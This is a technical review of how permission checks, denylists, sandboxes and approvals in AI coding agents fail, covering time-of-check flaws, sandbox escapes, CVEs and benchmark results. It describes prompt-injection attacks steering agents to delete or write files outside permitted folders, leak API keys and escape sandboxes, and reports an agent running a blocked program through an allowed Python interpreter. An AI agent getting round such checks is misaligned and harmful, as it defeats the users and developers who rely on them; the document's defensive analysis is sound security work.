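Reading the script as well would help, but only up to a point. A script might perform a long calculation and delete a folder if the answer is even. Predicting whether the folder will survive means working out the answer, which may take as long as running the script. Some programs never finish, so waiting for the result doesn't always work. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour.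 So no check can always answer "safe" or "unsafe" and be right about every program.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a useful check that can also answer "unknown". Many commands are simple enough to predict. For the rest, a sound check must not allow an action if what the check sees is compatible with a forbidden effect, even if the action is probably harmless. It can refuse the action or escalate the decision to a person or another model.

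In its auto mode, Claude Code applies this idea to programs that can run arbitrary code. According to Chen and Lin, it uses a built-in list to send interpreters, shells and similar programs to a model for review, even if the user has written an allow rule for them. This is better than letting the allow rule decide, because the model can consider the context. But the list still has to include every such program, and the ordinary rules apply to any that are missing.

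Escalating a command improves safety only if the reviewer has, or can get, information that the check lacked. For example, a reviewer who opens a script has more information than a filter that reads only the script's name. But users usually see a shell command as the same line of text that the filter misread, so they become responsible for the decision without being better informed. Chen and Lin note that model reviewers can hallucinate or be fooled by deliberately misleading text.

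A check that refuses every command whose effects are uncertain would also interrupt much of a coding agent's work, because the agent constantly runs scripts and tests. Users would eventually switch it off, so a check that is sound in theory may protect fewer people than a looser one they leave on. Better prediction of what commands will do helps partly because users have to approve fewer of them.

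### Why the same kind of list looks both weak and strong

Command denylists were much more effective in HarnessSecurity-Bench than in ShellSieve, where they looked almost worthless. When Zhu and colleagues turned denylists on in HarnessSecurity-Bench, attack success fell from 41.7% to 1.3%, so the lists prevented about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work with the lists on, perhaps because some of the blocked actions would have damaged their projects.

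Both results can be true because the studies address different questions. Chen and Lin ask whether any command performs the forbidden operation and passes the list, which a single example is enough to show. Zhu and colleagues ask how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeds. ShellSieve searches for one action that violates the soundness condition, while the benchmark measures how often violations occur among the actions that agents took. A list can therefore block nearly every attack in a benchmark and still fail to stop an attacker who searches for a command it misses.

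A denylist is also fairly well suited to stopping the fixed attacks. These attacks resemble ordinary project instructions, so an agent that follows one will probably choose a familiar command, which is the kind people remember to forbid. One typical setting in the benchmark blocks the standard command for deleting files. After a refusal, an agent with no particular reason to complete the harmful step may carry on with the user's task.

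Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that in some of the benchmark's tasks, the lists permitted tools or commands that could carry out a forbidden operation another way. They recommend that developers test such alternatives directly, and ShellSieve does something similar automatically.

Which result is the better guide depends on who chooses the command. The benchmark is more accurate for a well-meaning agent that makes a mistake or follows a generic injection not written for a particular product, and in those cases even a short denylist is worth having. The ShellSieve figures apply when an attacker can study the list and steer the agent's choice of command. Chen and Lin assume this kind of attacker, which is realistic for many projects because developers often keep the denylist in the same public repository as the code.

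An agent that was trying to cause harm would also belong with the second group, because it could try another command after a refusal. A language model can find alternatives, as one did in the ShellSieve study. The fall to 1.3% is therefore poor evidence about such an agent.

Neither study measures how well a denylist works in a full working session against an attacker who adapts to it. ShellSieve assumes that the attacker can dictate the agent's commands, which may be difficult in practice, and the benchmark doesn't let the attacker adapt. The same evidence is missing for stronger defences. Rashidi found that none of the reviewed papers on isolation had tested its own defence against the kind of search ShellSieve performs. Running that search inside the benchmark, with the same tasks and measures of harm, would show how much of the 97% reduction remains when the attacker adapts.

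## Approvals that stay valid after conditions change

A check can read a command correctly and still let through something it should have stopped, because the situation can change before the command runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU. Suppose a user tells a browser agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. With illustrative times, the purchase might go like this:

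- **0 seconds:** The agent reads the page, which shows a price of $500. The purchase is within the limit.
- **6 seconds:** While the model is still working out its next step, the page updates the price to $700.
- **10 seconds:** The agent clicks the "buy" button, which hasn't moved, and pays $700.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on this case and 13 similar ones, five of them on real websites. Every agent failed the tests in which a value changed or a time limit expired. Three agents passed the tests in which the page layout moved, because they select a named page element instead of a screen position. Agents are more exposed to such changes than most programs because one step of model reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

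The soundness condition for command checks needs one addition to cover this. The effect of an action *a* depends on the state of the world *s*, so write it as effect(*a*, *s*). The check examines the action in state *s*₁, but the action runs in state *s*₂. A sound check must guarantee this:

**If the check allows *a* in state *s*₁, then effect(*a*, *s*₂) is permitted.**

Perfect parsing doesn't help if the check uses only *s*₁, the state at approval. The scaffold must either prevent relevant changes before the action runs or check again in *s*₂, the state at execution.

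### An old flaw in file handling

Researchers described this kind of flaw in operating systems in the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996) analysed a version that affected Unix programs with administrator rights. To save data for an ordinary user, such a program might check whether the user may write to a file, then open the file by name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between those two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

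According to Bishop and Dilger, an attack requires an interval between a check and an action that relies on it, and an attacker who can change something relevant during that interval. The interval comes from the program's code, but the attacker's ability to interfere depends on the machine where the program runs. Their prototype searched source code for suspicious intervals and flagged 24 in the mail program sendmail. A person then had to work out whether an untrusted user could interfere during each one.

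They also explained why a file descriptor, the reference a program receives when it opens a file, is safer than a path. The system follows a path afresh each time it is used, so someone can change where it leads. A descriptor stays attached to the file that was opened, so a program that opens the file once and does everything through the descriptor can't end up at a different file. Claude Code addresses the same problem by confirming, when it opens a file, that the path still leads to the approved location.

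### Actions that start before the user decides

Claude Code's trust dialog protects a developer only if an unfamiliar repository can't cause harm before the developer answers. According to MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the public record for CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code could run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. Exploiting the flaw required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, in version 1.0.111.

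CVE-2026-21852 exposed credentials at the same point in start-up. Claude Code read a repository's settings as it loaded the project, and those settings could change where it sent model requests. It sent requests before showing the trust prompt, and those requests could reveal the user's API key. A malicious repository could therefore obtain the key even from someone who was about to refuse to trust it. The National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (January 2026) lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected and that version as the fix. GitHub scored the flaw 5.3.

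MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records another case, in which plugins for Yarn, which manages a project's software packages, could run before the user accepted the dialog. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.39 on machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. Anthropic thus had to fix the same trust check in at least three releases, because different parts of start-up could run before the user accepted.

These flaws don't quite fit the classic definition, because the action comes before the check and nothing needs to change afterward. Rashidi still treats CVE-2025-59536 as the same kind of race, since an action happens before the decision that should govern it, and places CVE-2026-21852 in the same interval. The repair differs, though, because rechecking the user's decision doesn't help if the user hasn't made one yet. The scaffold must instead postpone everything the project can influence until the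 user answers.

### Approved commands in changed surroundings

In Cursor's Auto-Run mode with an allowlist, the agent can run listed commands without asking. Until Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, the agent could also run certain commands built into the shell that were not on the list. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent change environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit from the shell, and this could change how commands the user trusted behaved. The flaw has a severity score of 7.2, and NVD published its entry in January 2026.

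A test of a date-formatting function may pass under one time zone setting and fail under another, even though the same command starts it. Someone who allowlists that command has judged what it does in its usual environment, but the list records only the command's text. In the Cursor flaw, the check also overlooked the commands that changed the environment. Fixing the check stops those commands from running unapproved, but every allowlist entry still depends on conditions that the list doesn't record.

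The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of this flaw when it assessed MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), and it recorded none for CVE-2025-59536 either. The databases classify the three main flaws under headings such as code injection, command injection and poorly protected credentials, not as timing flaws, so a count of advisories labelled TOCTOU would miss all three.

An approval can also become outdated without an attacker. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which several agent sessions worked on the same protected file. One session read the file and queued a change for approval. Another session then got its own change approved and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the scaffold rechecked who was asking, the path, the type of operation and the version of the permission. Nobody had revoked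 the approval, but the scaffold didn't check the version of the file, so it overwrote the newer work with a change based on the old version.

Adding a reviewer can make this worse, because the world keeps changing while the reviewer decides. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this delay in five simulated systems, including a network of connected devices and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when issued had become wrong eight simulation steps later. A fixed rule issued the approvals instead of a model, so the figures reflect the delay and not reviewer mistakes. The systems are too different from coding agents for the percentages to carry over, but a person who takes an hour to answer a prompt leaves a much longer gap than any model.

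### Three defences and a small improvement

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench to measure the problem in agents that use banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They started with 97 tasks from an existing benchmark and removed prompt-injection tasks and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They judged by hand that 56 of these could go wrong if something changed between one call and a later call that relied on it. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's main model.

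Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent plans, to encourage the agent to check the current state immediately before acting or to complete the work in one step. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of plan.

State integrity monitoring checks an agent's tool calls for risky sequences. A model first reads the descriptions of all the tools and labels each ordered pair in which the second tool's action could depend on the first tool's check. During the task, a program compares the agent's calls with those pairs and can stop a risky sequence and alert the user. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Tool descriptions explain what a tool does in general, but often don't show whether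 a particular request depends on an earlier result.

Tool fusing combines a risky pair of tools into one, so the model no longer pauses to reason between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The fused tool can still act on old information if something changes during that gap, unless the outside service locks the data. Fusing is also a poor fit for tasks where the model has to interpret the first result before deciding whether to make the second call.

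With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks counts once, that is a fall from about eight tasks to five, which is too few to estimate the size of the benefit with much confidence. It is unsurprising that vulnerabilities remained, since rewriting left most plans unchanged and the monitor missed most risky pairs, so those pairs were not fused either. These figures count opportunities for something to go wrong, not successful attacks. Fusing shortens the gap between calls, which makes each opportunity harder to exploit but doesn't lower the count, so the figures understate what fusing achieved.

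### Permissions that outlast their task

Some approvals remain in force after the reason for them has ended. A developer might let an agent edit a configuration file to fix one bug and forget to withdraw the permission. If the agent reads an injected instruction an hour later, it can still edit the file. Claude Code's option to save a permission rule for later sessions creates this risk by design, in return for fewer prompts.

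Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, proposes a system called PORTICO that ties temporary permissions to parts of a task. Before work starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use at first, what it may request later, what is forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission. In one example, the agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one source file to another:

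1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It requests access to the second file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and the permitted operations.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO withdraws the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

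The agent can't extend its permission by claiming it needs more time, because PORTICO ignores such claims. Only trusted events count, such as a test run that PORTICO started itself or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission and blocked every forbidden write attempted in six further tests. The other version allowed all of these actions. This difference follows almost directly from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the mechanism works. They don't show how often old permissions cause harm in practice.

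Agents completed fewer tasks under PORTICO. In one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed allowlist, though 8% of the allowlist runs went outside the task's permitted scope and none of PORTICO's did. In a separate test on real repositories, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 task-model combinations, while the version without expiry completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models didn't ask for a new one. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could determine whether developers use them.

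PORTICO also works only if every action passes through it and it correctly identifies what each action will touch. When it can't classify a shell command, it asks for approval or refuses, but a command it misclassifies could still exceed the limits.

Commercial products usually leave it to the user to end a permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research and open-source permission systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke earlier permissions, but few of the research systems did. Being able to revoke a permission helps only if the user remembers it, whereas PORTICO withdraws it automatically.

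### The cost of checking again

The obvious remedy for a stale approval is to repeat the check just before each action, which a program can do quickly. Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to a web page while the model plans and cancels the action if it finds any. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step and stopped every failure in their 14 test cases, each run ten times. Telling the model to watch for page updates made no difference.

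However, a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, because browsers don't let an outside program check a page and act on it in one indivisible step. Many pages also change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and each change can cancel an action and alert the user. A narrower recheck would interrupt the user less often but could miss something important, as happened when the scaffold rechecked everything about an approval except the file's version.

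*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that records what each approval depends on, links it to the current state of the task, and allows it to be used only once. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the old approval no longer works. If the program crashes after claiming an approval, it can't claim it again and risk paying twice. Where the database allows it, EffectMatch also holds changes back until it has compared them with what the company approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change and let every correct one through. But someone has to specify the approved result in advance, and the system has to account for every way an action could make a lasting change.

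Another option is to estimate how long an approval will last. The method in *Approved Too Late* divides the distance from a safety limit by the recent rate of change. If a reading is four units below its limit and has been rising by one unit per step, the approval lasts for about four steps. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, but it may also refuse actions that would have been fine. The method suits measurements that drift gradually better than files, which can change completely in one step.

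Asking a person again is far more burdensome than running any of these automatic checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often leads users to grant broad, remembered approvals, while asking too rarely leaves old permissions in force. A time limit alone doesn't solve this, because a permission can expire halfway through a task or remain valid long after the task ends. It makes more sense for software to recheck the facts every time and involve the user only when a change affects the decision.

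For a single file or database record, the scaffold can often check that the version is still the approved one and write the change in one indivisible operation, so nothing can change in between. Shell commands are much harder to protect, because their effects may depend on environment variables, scripts, installed programs and remote services. Cancelling the approval whenever any of these changed would constantly interrupt the agent, since its own work changes many of them.

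## Checks on one route when other routes reach the same resource

Suppose a developer wants to stop a coding agent from changing one file, such as the settings file that controls how their computer logs in to a company server. The scaffold has a rule that blocks its file-editing tool from changing that file. Even if the rule handles every path correctly and nothing changes between the check and the edit, the agent can still alter the file with a shell command, because the rule applies only to the editing tool. Many of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe this kind of bypass.

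Several components on an ordinary computer could change that settings file:

- the scaffold's editing tool
- a shell command that copies, moves or edits files
- an interpreter such as Python, running code the agent has written
- the project's tests, build scripts or package installer, which can all start other programs
- an MCP server with access to the same disk
- an editor extension or background service that runs outside the agent's sandbox and acts on files the agent has written

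A rule on the editing tool is therefore at the wrong layer, because it covers only one way to reach the file that needs protection. Complete mediation would require a check on every route to that file.

The soundness condition for command checks took for granted that every action reaches the check. An action that never reaches it goes ahead as if the check had allowed it, so a sound system must also meet this condition:

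**Every action that can affect the resource must pass through the check.**

Coverage is the share of consequential actions that reach the check, and the condition requires it to be 100%. Coverage is separate from fidelity, because a rule can work from a perfectly accurate description of each edit and still have poor coverage if the agent makes most of its changes through the shell.

Some scaffolds try to extend their file rules to the shell by looking for commands that write files, but this again requires predicting what a command will do. GitLab's advisory database describes CVE-2026-25723, in which Claude Code did not properly validate certain combinations of ordinary text commands. These combinations could write to places its file restrictions covered, including the folder that holds Claude Code's own settings. An attack required the mode that accepts edits without asking, and Anthropic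 has released a fix.

### Path limits in six products

The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues shows how much results can differ between products that all have a path limit. In its four path-limit tasks, the project's files describe an extra closing or activation step as part of the job. This step runs a helper program that writes or deletes a file outside the permitted folders. In the two allowlist tasks, the files similarly describe an unlisted program as a required validation tool.

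The table gives the attack success rates. The overall figures for path limits include only the four products that can run with the limit off.

| Product | Path limit off | Path limit on | Allowlist off | Allowlist on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| gptme | 90.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen Code | 92.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 18.3% |
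| Gemini CLI | always on | 95.0% | 100.0% | 41.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | always on | 90.0% | 100.0% | 41.7% |
| Overall | 95.0% | 46.9% | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The path limit stopped every harmful effect in two of the products and almost none in the others, so the overall fall to 46.9% doesn't match the result for any single product.

Codex's path limit is a sandbox setting that lets programs read most of the disk but write only to the working folder. The operating system applies this limit to a command and to any program the command starts, so it still applied when a helper program did the writing.

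Claude Code's result is harder to explain. The harmful effect occurred in 39 of 40 checks with the limit off and in 39 of 40 with it on, and the paper gives no reason. Perhaps the limit applied to Claude Code's file tools but not to a helper program that opened files itself, which would match Anthropic's description of its file rules. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but it may have been off throughout, because the researchers kept other settings, including sandboxes, the same in each comparison.

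That explanation is a guess, because the paper lists a typical path setting only for Codex. Claude Code's sandbox may not have been part of the test, so the result is weak evidence that the sandbox fails. The reason gptme's limit worked is also unconfirmed.

Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot have path limits that users can't turn off, so attack success rates with and without the limits can't be compared. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the limits can have lowered it by at most five percentage points in Gemini CLI and ten in GitHub Copilot.

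In the four products with a comparison, task utility barely changed, from 81.6% to 81.9%. The limits that worked in Codex and gptme blocked little legitimate work, probably because the tasks only required writing inside the project.

### Allowlists and what they let in

The products ranked in almost the opposite order with allowlists as with path limits. Codex and gptme, which stopped every attack with path limits, let most attacks through with allowlists, while Claude Code and Qwen Code did much better. A path limit restricts where a program can write, so it can't prevent damage inside the permitted folder. An allowlist restricts which programs the agent can start, so it can block a harmful program even if nothing limits where that program could write. The paper gives no reason why the allowlists in Codex and gptme stopped so few attacks.

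How much the allowlists helped also depended on the task. When the agent worked on code that displays tables, allowlists cut attack success across the six products from 98.3% to 28.3%. When it worked on code that interprets command-line options, they cut it only from 97.8% to 71.7%. In one run of the command-line task, Qwen Code's allowlist blocked the unauthorised program, but the agent later ran it through a Python interpreter that the list allowed.

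This agent had no hidden aim. It had a reason to find another way because the project's files described the program as a necessary part of the job. A check that relies on the agent giving up after a refusal will fail when the agent believes the blocked step is necessary.

Restricting which MCP tools an agent can call has the same weakness. In two of the benchmark's three tasks on tool permissions, the attack tries to get the agent to use a privileged tool. Restricting the tools cut attack success in those tasks from 83.3% to 8.3%. In the third task, the attack uses false business records to encourage the agent to delete protected evidence and change access rights. Attack success fell only from 81.7% to 77.1% in that task, because some of the remaining operations could still change the protected data.

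### A sandbox around only part of the agent

Enforcing the check in the operating system closes many of these routes, but only for processes inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but the agent's file tools run outside it and rely on their own path rules.

CVE-2026-88968 arose from the interaction of these two arrangements. In macOS versions of Claude Code before 2.1.251, code inside the sandbox could cause an edit by Claude Code to land outside the project folder, according to rulestack's *Claude Code below 2.1.251...* (2026). Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes what appears to be the same flaw as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem and notes that the logs showed no permission denials.

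Anthropic had already fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2026-39861, in version 2.1.64. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) explains that programs in the sandbox could create symbolic links to locations outside the project. If Claude Code later wrote to a path through such a link, its unsandboxed process changed the file outside the project without asking the user. According to GitLab, a reliable attack also needed a prompt injection to make the agent run code in the sandbox.

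Neither the sandboxed program nor Claude Code could have written outside the project on its own, but together they could. In the notation for stale approvals, let *a* be the sandboxed command, *b* the later edit, and *s* the machine's starting state. Both effect(*a*, *s*) and effect(*b*, *s*) are permitted, but *a* changes the state to *s′*, and effect(*b*, *s′*) is forbidden. A check that evaluates each action in the starting state will allow both.

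An engineer who tests the sandbox and the file tools separately could therefore find nothing wrong with either. Tests have to include sequences in which one component prepares something for another. Running the file tools under the same restrictions as the shell would be a more reliable fix, because a redirected edit would then fail at the same boundary. The scaffold would need a separate way to make the occasional edit the user wants outside the project.

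### Trusted programs that act on the agent's files

Even if all the agent's processes run inside the sandbox, the agent can still write files that programs outside the sandbox will use. A software project contains many files that tell other programs what to run. An editor may read them to find the right version of Python, and Git, the program that tracks changes to code, may read them to find a helper program. If the agent can write these files, it can influence programs that have more access than it does.

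Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) collected cases from Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. They work at Pillar Security, which sells protection for computers that run agents. They distinguish between what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox do with the files it writes. A sandbox can perfectly enforce the limits on what the agent runs and writes and still have no control over those outside programs.

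One of the flaws in Cursor involved a project's Python environment, a folder that holds the version of Python the project uses. The sandbox let the agent change this folder because it was inside the project. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then looked for available versions of Python and started the one the agent had changed. This ran the agent's code without the sandbox's limits, even though the sandbox's rules allowed every write the agent made. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

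In another case, Cursor ran commands from a project's hook settings outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0.

The report says that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use, but only four of its seven findings closely match that description. In a fifth, which affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the agent could ask Docker, a background service with wide access to the machine, to do work that the agent could not do itself. The other two involved a command allowlist that relied on a program's name and a sandbox that allowed everything its developers had not thought to block. So trusted software outside the sandbox played a part in most of the findings, but better control of the agent's files would not have prevented them all.

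The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors released patches, while Google downgraded its two findings. Google considered them hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or rely on the user trusting a malicious repository. That makes an attack less likely, but it leaves much of the protection to the user's decision to trust the repository. Users normally make that decision when they open a project, so they can't account for what the agent later adds.

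Official advisories confirm that the pattern also occurs outside Pillar's tests. CVE-2026-25725, which Anthropic fixed in Claude Code 2.1.2, let malicious code in the sandbox create a settings file containing hooks. GitLab reports that these hooks ran with the host's privileges when the user restarted Claude Code. This kind of flaw is hard to notice because the harmful action may happen in a later session, with no obvious connection to the one that wrote the file.

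Codex had a related flaw, CVE-2026-19592, in which Git could start a helper program outside the command sandbox without asking the user. Grith, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI fixed it in version 0.131.0 by closing that particular route. Anthropic appears to have taken a broader approach in Claude Code, which overrides the dangerous setting whenever it calls Git. The override applies only to Claude Code's own Git calls, so a separate editor that opens the same project needs its own protection.

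Blocking writes to the whole project would stop these attacks but also prevent the agent from doing its job. Blocking only the files that can start programs is more practical, but it requires a list of them, and every new extension can make another kind of file dangerous. Cohen and colleagues recommend treating such files as sensitive and, where possible, running the programs that read them under the same limits as the agent.

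### What each layer can guarantee

A rule on a tool can guarantee only what happens through that tool. It is still useful, because agents often make accidental mistakes through the normal editing tool. The tool call also gives the scaffold useful information, including the file to be changed and the exact text to be inserted. A command allowlist can guarantee which programs the agent starts directly, but not what those programs do next, which matters most if one of them is an interpreter.

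The operating system handles every attempt to open a local file, whichever program makes it. A sandbox enforced by the operating system can therefore guarantee that no program inside it writes to a forbidden location, without recognising the command or predicting its effects. The same applies to network access. In the benchmark's network tasks, installing or testing the project automatically triggered harmful requests, so a check on the text of the original command could easily have missed them. Network limits cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, although they also blocked legitimate downloads.

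This guarantee holds only if the sandbox contains every process that acts for the agent and has no serious faults. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS Host Files* (2026) reports two such faults in Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating agents. They could expose files or local communication channels outside the permitted folder. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, and there were no reports of anyone exploiting them. Lower-level boundaries can fail too, but repairing a shared boundary protects every route that passes through it, while a rule on one tool protects only that tool.

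A check closer to the resource must also be impossible for the agent to skip. rulestack tested a Claude Code rule against sending code to a shared repository and found that it stopped eight of 14 methods, while five others succeeded. A check that ran inside Git caught all five, but Git has options that skip it. If the repository's server makes the check instead, the agent can't avoid it by changing how it calls Git. For a remote resource, the service that holds the data is usually the only component that handles every request.

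A sandbox also can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one in a file the agent may change. Preventing bad edits requires a check with more information about the task, such as a review of the proposed change. A sandbox can't control what a trusted program outside it does after reading the agent's work, either. That program must run under similar limits or wait until someone has reviewed the agent's files before acting on them. If a developer opens the project in an ordinary editor that does neither, the agent can affect anything the editor's automatic tools can reach.

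## Tools and connections added without checks

Even a scaffold that guards every route to a file can lose that protection when someone adds a tool. Its developers wrote the checks for the tools they knew about, but an agent can gain new abilities long afterwards:

- An MCP server can add several tools at once, such as tools for searching a database and sending email.
- A skill is a text file of instructions for a certain kind of task. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that the agent carries out these instructions with its user's permissions.
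- A plug-in adds code or settings to the scaffold itself.
- An embedded browser lets the agent open web pages and files inside the coding tool.
- A subagent is another model session that the agent starts to handle part of a task.
- A repository's own settings can define MCP servers or hooks, which the scaffold may load when someone opens the project.

Sometimes the agent chooses the new tool. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install discontinued MCP servers they know from their training data, and that these servers have high-severity flaws nobody is fixing. An approval prompt would help only if the user knew the server was discontinued, and they can't tell that from its name.

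### The default for an unlisted tool

A tool policy is a list that gives a decision for each tool on it: allow, ask the user, or refuse. The scaffold also needs a default for tools that aren't on the list. Let *L* be the set of listed tools, *P*(*t*) the listed decision for a tool *t*, and *d* the default. Then:

**decision(*t*) = *P*(*t*) if *t* is in *L*, and *d* otherwise.**

A new tool isn't on the list *L* at first, so the default *d* alone determines what the agent may do with it. Suppose a support team's agent has two listed tools, one for reading tickets and one for adding comments. An update to the ticket server then adds a tool that deletes tickets. If the default is to allow, the agent can immediately delete tickets, although nobody decided that it should. A default of refusing blocks the call until someone adds an entry for the tool.

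Saltzer and Schroeder's case for allowlists applies here too. A tool left off the allowlist won't work, so someone soon notices, but an unchecked tool may go unnoticed until it does some damage.

The more tools an agent has, the more likely it is that someone forgot to add a check to at least one of them. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, and each independently has a 5% chance of lacking a check. The chance that all 20 have one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one lacks a check is about 64%. With 50 tools, it would be about 92%.

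The 5% is an illustration, and real tools are not independent. Tools from the same server usually pass through the same code in the scaffold, so they tend to all have checks or all lack them. If a single shared fault with a 5% chance of occurring removes every check, the chance of a gap is 5%, but the gap leaves all 20 tools unchecked. If the developers always forget exactly one tool, the chance of a gap is 100%. The average number of unchecked tools is one in all of these cases. Shared code makes gaps rarer but larger, which is often preferable because one test can expose the fault and one repair can fix it.

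Refusing any unlisted tool by default makes it less dangerous when developers forget to list one, though they will forget just as often. The 64% is then the chance that at least one tool won't work until someone adds it to the list.

The default doesn't affect tools that are already listed, though, and listing a general-purpose tool such as a shell lets the agent do nearly anything. People who tire of adding tools one by one may also approve everything from a server, including tools it adds later.

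### Tool permissions and project trust in the benchmark

Tool permissions are on by default more often than most other checks. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that 29 products have them, and 22 of those turn them on by default.

The benchmark's typical settings for Codex resemble the two defaults. With tool permissions on, Codex has a list of approved tools and asks before running them, while with permissions off it has no list and approves calls automatically. The table gives attack success rates for tool permissions and for project trust, which controls whether the scaffold uses the settings, instructions and programs that come with a repository.

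| Product | Tool permissions off | Tool permissions on | Project trusted | Project untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100.0% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 81.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 30.0% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 0.0% (did not start) |
| gptme | 98.3% | 70.0% | 28.3% (no trust setting) | not available |
| Qwen Code | 93.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 90.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
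| Overall | 82.2% | 54.2% | 75.3% | 40.3% |

Restricting tools lowered attack success from 82.2% to 54.2%, while the share of work finished barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.9%. The drop in attack success ranged from 15 percentage points in Claude Code to 51.7 in Codex. Attacks still succeeded partly because some of the tools left available to the agent could change protected data.

Gemini CLI skews the overall project-trust result because it refused to start in all 40 trials with an untrusted project, which prevented both the attacks and the work. In the other four products with a trust setting, leaving the project untrusted lowered attack success from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the products still passed every work check. Developers can therefore often leave a project untrusted and get their work done, although about half of the harmful effects still occurred.

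Three of those four products let through 30 of 60 harmful effects, and Qwen Code let through 31. Such similar results suggest that distrusting the project blocked much the same attacks in each product. Some attacks probably got through because a trust setting limits what the scaffold loads automatically, but the agent can still read misleading advice in the project's ordinary files. One task, for example, presents downloading and running outside code as a routine release check.

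gptme has no trust setting, yet its attack success rate was lower than that of any other product working on a trusted project. It may act on fewer of the things a repository supplies, which would leave less for a trust setting to block. The benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

### Servers that come with a project

A repository that defines its own MCP servers gives everyone who opens the project the same tools, which is convenient for a team. It also lets anyone who can change the repository choose which tools other people's agents connect to.

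JetBrains, which makes programming tools, fixed a flaw of this kind in Junie CLI, its coding agent for the command line. According to Cornelißen, an untrusted project's MCP configuration could make versions before 26.8.3 run code, and there was no approval step to bypass. The flaw, CVE-2026-111091, has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, and JetBrains published the advisory in mid-October 2026.

JetBrains gives no further details, so the advisory doesn't establish at what point the code ran. The timing matters because connecting to a server on the same machine usually involves several steps:

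1. The scaffold reads the server's entry in the configuration.
2. It starts the server, which is an ordinary program.
3. The server sends a list of its tools, and the scaffold adds their descriptions to the model's context.
4. The model requests one of the tools.

Even a perfectly reliable permission check at step 4 can come too late, because the server has been running since step 2 and may have done damage before the model requested anything. The scaffold therefore must get approval before it starts the server. It must also check each tool call, because someone who approves a server for looking up documents hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete them.

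### Runs with nobody to ask

Many companies run agents automatically, for example to review each proposed change to a project. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the scaffold has to turn "ask the user" into either "allow" or "refuse". If it is set to "allow", every action that would have needed the user's approval goes ahead without it. These runs may also handle the least trustworthy material, since strangers can propose changes to many public projects.

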